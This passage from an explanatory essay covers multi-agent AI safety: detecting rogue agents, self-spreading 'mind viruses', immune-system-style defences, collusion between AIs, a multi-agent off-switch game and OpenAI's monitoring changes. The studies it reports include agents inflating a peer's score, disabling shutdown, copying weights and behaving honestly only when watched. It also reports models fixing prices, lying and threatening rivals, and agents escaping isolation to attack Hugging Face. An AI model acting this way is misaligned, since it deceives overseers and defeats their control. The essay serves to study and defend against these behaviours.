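A second test would help if it made different mistakes. With the same error rates, it would confirm about nine of the rogues and clear all but one of the loyal agents. But if the first test flagged an agent because its job was unusual, such as handling passwords or reading hostile messages, a similar test would probably flag it again.

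An AI collective can tolerate more false alarms than a body can, because it can load another copy of a deleted agent within minutes. In autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes, the body often can't replace the tissue it destroys. The collective is more like a honeybee colony, where the queen soon replaces eggs that workers destroy by mistake.

The copy won't have the deleted agent's context, though, which could be important. An agent may look abnormal because it has discovered something the others don't know. Deleting it would then remove the evidence that the rest of the group was wrong.

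### Spotting liars and listening to lone voices

Anthropic tested whether agents can recognise an unreliable peer. A Claude model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. Each scout reported part of the truth, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The model didn't know that any scout might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out, because the lies eventually contradicted other scouts' reports.

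Newer models generally did better. As the lying scout lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. This gives some support to the idea that more capable agents would be better at policing. But the liar was a script that did not hide its pattern, and the other three scouts were honest. If two scouts had shared the same false belief, an honest scout that contradicted them could have looked like the liar.

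Another of Anthropic's tests required agents to listen to a peer that disagreed with the group. Groups of four had to choose between two options in cases such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts all the agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better. The group could choose well only if an agent realised that its private information mattered and the others took it seriously.

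Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 cases. Groups running the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups make the same mistake because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

Anthropic notes that making agents more sceptical would make them harder to fool, but they may then ignore a peer with decisive evidence. A trusting group might let a rogue frame a loyal member, while a sceptical group might dismiss the only member that had noticed a rogue. People handle this problem with institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Anthropic says that agents have no equivalent yet.

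### A warning that works like a vaccine

The most successful defence tested so far, and one of the simplest, is a paragraph in an agent's standing instructions warning it about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". When Papadopoulos and colleagues added this warning, it gave nearly total protection against their mind viruses. It still worked when they tried to evolve viruses that would get past it.

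Protected agents often cured infected ones by persuading them to rewrite their instructions. After one such conversation, an agent left itself a note to assume that its files could be compromised and to consult other agents when in doubt. Horizontal transmission can therefore also help the defenders by letting them correct infected agents, whereas T cells kill cancer cells rather than correct them.

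The viruses in these tests were fairly easy to spot because they asked agents to copy text into their files and pass it on. A warning about ideas gives an agent little to look for if the influence is hidden in an apparent liking for a number, as it was in the experiments with lions. A warning might also make agents reject useful advice from their peers, a kind of autoimmunity.

Other changes had weaker effects. Agents trusted messages less when they appeared to come from a social network. Giving agents a task also reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents worked on the task instead of passing on the virus. Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to infect.

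### The Agent-Native Immune System

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes building such defences into agents in six layers. The lowest uses secure hardware to prove an agent's identity, and the second isolates the agent from dangerous operations. The next two monitor the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. The top two check messages between agents and distribute new defences to the whole group.

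Shen and colleagues call these defences vaccines. A vaccine could be a written rule, or a small adjustment to the model's internal workings that steers it away from harmful reasoning. Before releasing a vaccine, the system would test it on a set of harmless actions, much as the thymus tests T cells on the body's own proteins, and reject it if it blocked too many of those actions. Shen and colleagues call the share of harmless actions blocked the Autoimmunity Rate and suggest a typical limit of 1% to 5%.

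That limit is too high for a large collective. If 10,000 agents each took 100 harmless actions a day, a system at the limit would wrongly block 10,000 to 50,000 actions every day. Shen and colleagues acknowledge they have no good method for choosing the limit.

The design also handles correlated failure badly. It gives each agent a health score and measures the order of the group as

1 − *σ*/*μ*,

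where *μ* is the average score and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose nine of ten agents are perfectly healthy, with a score of 1, and one rogue has a score of 0. The average is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the group's order is about 0.67. Now suppose that all ten agents have gone wrong together and each has a score of 0.2. Their scores don't vary at all, so the group's order is a perfect 1. Since the system steps up its defences when order falls too low, it might respond to the single rogue but not to the collapse of the whole group.

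Sharing vaccines creates another risk, because a compromised agent could distribute a harmful one. Agents would check the hardware-backed signature on each vaccine, but a genuine member converted by a mind virus could still sign a harmful one. The design also checks how well each vaccine works after its release, which might catch some harmful vaccines.

Shen and colleagues describe the proposal as a conceptual framework and say they haven't yet run large-scale experiments on its false alarms, speed or the attacks it might miss. Isolation, limited permissions and signed messages are well established in ordinary computer security, so these parts are the most likely to work. There is much less reason to trust the parts modelled on T cells and vaccines.

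### Whose rules would the police enforce?

Shen and colleagues compare an agent's values to a constitution and its immune system to a police force. They accept that an agent with strong defences but bad values might put its own survival above human welfare. Their measure of consistency has the same limitation, because it counts how many of an agent's reasoning steps fit its declared goal. An agent that pursued a harmful goal single-mindedly would get a perfect score.

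Shulman argued that well-policed copies of one saved mind could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. Billions of copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents.

If a collective turned against people, better policing of its members would make things worse for people. Suppose that 9,990 of the 10,000 agents in the earlier example had adopted a harmful goal and the other 10 still obeyed people. If the collective policed its members for loyalty to the new goal, a detector that caught 95% of dissenters would find nine or ten of the agents people could still trust. Agents infected with harmful ideologies have already called for purges of teammates that stuck to their original task.

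The same is true of the reference copy. If people control it, restoring a member returns that member to a version they approved. But a collective that controls the copy can replace it and then delete every member that still matches the original.

Shulman proposes that distrustful groups of copies enforce treaties through joint monitoring teams. Each group would contribute members, and every member would have an independent way to alert the outside world. Such a team could give people some protection if it included agents of their own, because even a single loyal agent could report that the rest had turned against humans, as long as the others couldn't block its alarm.

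## Does cooperation among AIs make people safer?

If two AI systems fought over the computers that run a city's power grid, people would suffer whichever system won. If they worked together, they could restore power sooner after a storm, but they could also hold the city to ransom. Whether cooperation among AIs makes people safer depends on what the AIs would do with it and who could stop them. One proposal is to have several AIs keep each other in check.

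### One AI or many?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue tentatively, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, that people would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares them. If many survive, about a tenth of them will. With 20 AIs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%.

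One allied AI among 20 might not be enough to protect anybody. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect people to survive if a critical mass of the AIs is on their side. Even without a critical mass, people might gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

The main danger is that the AIs fight a long war and people die as bystanders. Suppose people have a 10% chance of doing well under a single AI, a 40% chance among many AIs that keep the peace, and no chance if the AIs are at war. Many AIs are then better for people than one as long as the chance of war is below 75%. If people's chance of doing well in peacetime were only 12%, the chance of war would have to be below 17%.

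The argument also depends on the AIs turning out differently from each other. If all 20 are copies of one model, they may all be friendly or all be hostile, and the chance of having an ally falls back to 10%. The starting figure matters too. If 90% of AIs shared humanity's values, a single AI would probably be friendly, but a group of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one hostile member. The danger would then depend largely on how much damage that member could do before the others stopped it.

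Several AIs may not coexist for long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first AI able to attack its potential rivals will want to disable them all. In their model, only one AI remains if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second AI arrives far too late. Any lag at all favours the attacker, so a defence that takes as long to prepare as the attack will fail.

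Cyberattacks may be quicker to prepare than defences, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. A defender with enough resources to find nearly every flaw could reverse this. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more developers compete, which would help several AIs survive. But developers in a close race may have less time to give their AIs good values, and the argument for having many AIs is weaker if fewer of them side with people.

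The model leaves out bargaining. AIs that could make binding promises might share power instead of attacking each other. If they also agreed on a common policy towards people, people would be dealing with a single party again.

### Would rival AIs collude?

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people could use very capable AIs to check each other, because the AIs would collude only under certain conditions, which people can avoid creating. Suppose one AI designs a power station, several others look for faults, and another estimates the cost. If they have different training, information and tasks, a reviewer has little to gain by hiding a fault and can't be sure that the others will hide it too.

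A conspiracy also becomes harder to maintain as it grows. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 30% chance of reporting a hidden danger, the chance that all ten stay silent is less than 3%. If the reviewers are copies that all react the same way, that chance rises to 70%.

Critics usually reply that AIs may coordinate much more easily than people. They might merge, as Dai suggested, or read each other's code. Two FairBots cooperate even if they meet only once, so keeping AIs from having a shared history may not prevent collusion. But FairBot has to see the other program's code, which people could withhold, and nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave. Drexler's case is therefore stronger for today's systems than for future ones that can verify each other's promises.

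Collusion doesn't always require such advanced methods. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, AI models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each from a different company. The models could email each other under pseudonyms, and began to coordinate prices when they learned their machines would compete on the same busy street.

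The models colluded even though different companies made them, but having different makers may not have helped them trust each other. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. All three models had the same task, a way to communicate and a simulated year of dealings ahead of them. This is close to the opposite of what Drexler recommends, so the contest is a poor test of his proposal. But it shows that using models from different companies isn't enough to prevent collusion.

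### Agents that accept correction only when alone

A group of AIs can also escape human control without conspiring. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies this by extending a 2017 model in which a single agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person. Acting at once and switching off are both worth 0 on average, but waiting is worth 5, because a sensible person will approve the action only if it is good. Uncertainty about what people want therefore gives the agent a reason to defer to them.

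This reason is weaker if the agent thinks people make mistakes. Let *μ* be the value it expects the action to have, *σ* its uncertainty about that value (the standard deviation of a normal distribution), and *β* how error-prone it thinks people are. The agent will wait only if *μ* is between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*.

Agrawal and colleagues then imagine two countries whose AIs both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each AI can respond at once, wait for its government or switch off. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

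| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is switched off, A prefers to wait, because waiting gives it 5 and acting gives it 4. B prefers to wait when A is switched off, so each AI accepts human control when it is alone. When both are running, they both wait and get 6 each if each expects the other to wait, but they both act without approval and get only 3 each if each expects the other to act. Assuming B will either act or wait, A does better by acting if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act.

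In this case, cooperation between the AIs would help people stay in control. If each AI could prove to the other that it would wait, both could leave the decision to their governments.

The problem can also arise between AIs that aren't rivals. Agrawal and colleagues consider agents that all receive the same payoff as the people they serve. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, any number of agents that would each wait alone will also wait as a group. A slight departure from this can change the result. When *σ* and *β* are both 1, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth no more than 0.5, so it waits at 0.4. But if the two actions are worth an extra 0.15 together and the other agent acts, this agent expects its own action to add 0.55, so it acts too.

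Agrawal and colleagues call a group uncorrectable if an agent acts without approval in at least one equilibrium. Their result shows that an agent could act without approval, but not how likely that is. In their model, the agents choose at the same time and can't talk to each other first.

### Organisations that behave worse than their members

Experiments with language models have found a similar gap between groups and individuals. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents with different roles, using the same model for both. Ten were consulting jobs inspired by US enforcement cases. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had sought through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to build software,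 one system for recommending news and one for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. For the consulting jobs, another language model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. They also refused more jobs, and refusals got top marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also scored the single agents higher on ethics, 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

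Dividing up the work seems to have caused part of the problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only had to search the web or forecast profits didn't. The other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped including the objectors. This had much the same effect as policing, except that it silenced the members that were following Claude's principles.

Reviewers didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news project, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it, even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

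The gap varies with the model and the task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the organisations' ethics penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis project. It stayed at 0.14 in the news project because the new model improved single agents and organisations equally. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 Mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Developers therefore can't tell from tests of one agent how a group will behave, even when the next version of the model looks safer.

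### Do models protect each other from shutdown?

Using AIs to check other AIs also requires the checker to report failures that could get another system shut down. In 2026, Potter and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a job that put a peer agent at risk. In some scenarios, the agent had to score the peer's work, which was too poor to pass. In others, it had to move or delete files on a server that held the peer's weights. The agent could also see a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which summarised how well the two had worked together before. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer.

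Some agents inflated the peer's score, changed a settings file to disable the shutdown, or copied the weights to another server. Some behaved honestly only when they thought people were watching. Others, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the job. Agents were more likely to protect a peer with a high trust score.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust score. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

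The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this test protected the person about as much as they protected an AI. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect peers more. Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less.

### Training agents to cooperate or compete

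Training can change how agents treat each other, but each approach Anderson considers risks a different failure. Training agents to work as a team makes collusion more likely and can make them harder to monitor. Limits on how much text they can write reward shorthand, which people may struggle to follow.

If each agent is instead rewarded for its own contribution, it has an incentive to free-ride and keep secrets, as described earlier. For example, research agents that can see each other's code might deliberately make their work hard to understand.

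Competitive training might make agents harder to exploit, but it could also teach them to exploit others. An agent that learns to resist pressure from rivals may also resist people's attempts to correct its current goal.

In Vending-Bench Arena, according to Anderson, Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic trained them to withstand hostile agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic, too, found that training in business skills and resistance to hostile agents contributed to misbehaviour, so it left that training out when it made Opus 4.8.

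Anderson says the bad behaviour then disappeared, but Andon Labs' own report, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, says that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. The model no longer lied about refunds or used its control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

The change probably had a downside. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on the model, notes that the model got somewhat worse at dealing with hostile situations and with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads. The review gives the missing training as the likely reason. In a collective, an agent that is easier to trick makes it easier for a rogue member or an outsider to compromise the group.

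Later models went back to the old tactics. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and that it lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. When it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. An AI that betrays other AIs isn't necessarily kinder to people. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 breaking agreements with rivals, inventing bids from suppliers and ignoring customers who were owed refunds.

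Anderson doubts that developers can solve this by adding another AI to penalise bad behaviour during training. As long as the behaviour earns a reward, agents have a reason to hide it better or to collude with the AI that grades them.

### Whose messages should an agent trust?

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes these as instructions that come from other agents outside sanctioned channels. OpenAI also wants agents to stay within their task and permissions when other agents try to persuade them otherwise, and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

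This training addresses a weakness. An agent that had hesitated over the attack continued when a stranger posted "GO", and a more suspicious agent might not have. OpenAI still wants agents to communicate through its official tool.

But useful messages can also arrive through unofficial channels. The veto that stopped an agent from emailing a dataset's owner appeared on the same message board as the order to go ahead with the attack. The Claude agents that fought over a backend had no official channel when the fight began, and many of their truces started with notes attached to code. If they had dismissed every such note, they might have kept fighting.

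Agents could reduce this problem by treating a stranger's message as information to check rather than an order to obey. Such a message could lead an agent to pause or consult a person, but could never give it permission to do more. A rogue member could still abuse this rule by sending false alarms that kept loyal agents from working. The rule also wouldn't protect against harmful orders from an official coordinator that somebody had taken over.

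As well as relying on training, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools during training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have caught the July agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after learning what the agents had done.

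The monitors could fail in the same way as the agents they watch. Anderson recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family. This is close to Drexler's advice and would help against an idea or trigger that affects only one kind of model.

A company can impose such measures only on agents it controls. In the study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation considering deploying agents first work out the minimum level of shared governance it can count on among all the agents that will interact. It should then look for controls that work at that level and decide whether to deploy at all.

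For example, an insurer can decide which messages its own claims-processing agents may trust. If it sends an agent to a marketplace shared with other companies, it needs them to agree to common rules. On the open internet, it may have nobody to make an agreement with. The July incident suggests that organisations should apply the rule to every place their agents could reach, because OpenAI had planned for its agents to stay isolated on its own machines, but they found a way out.
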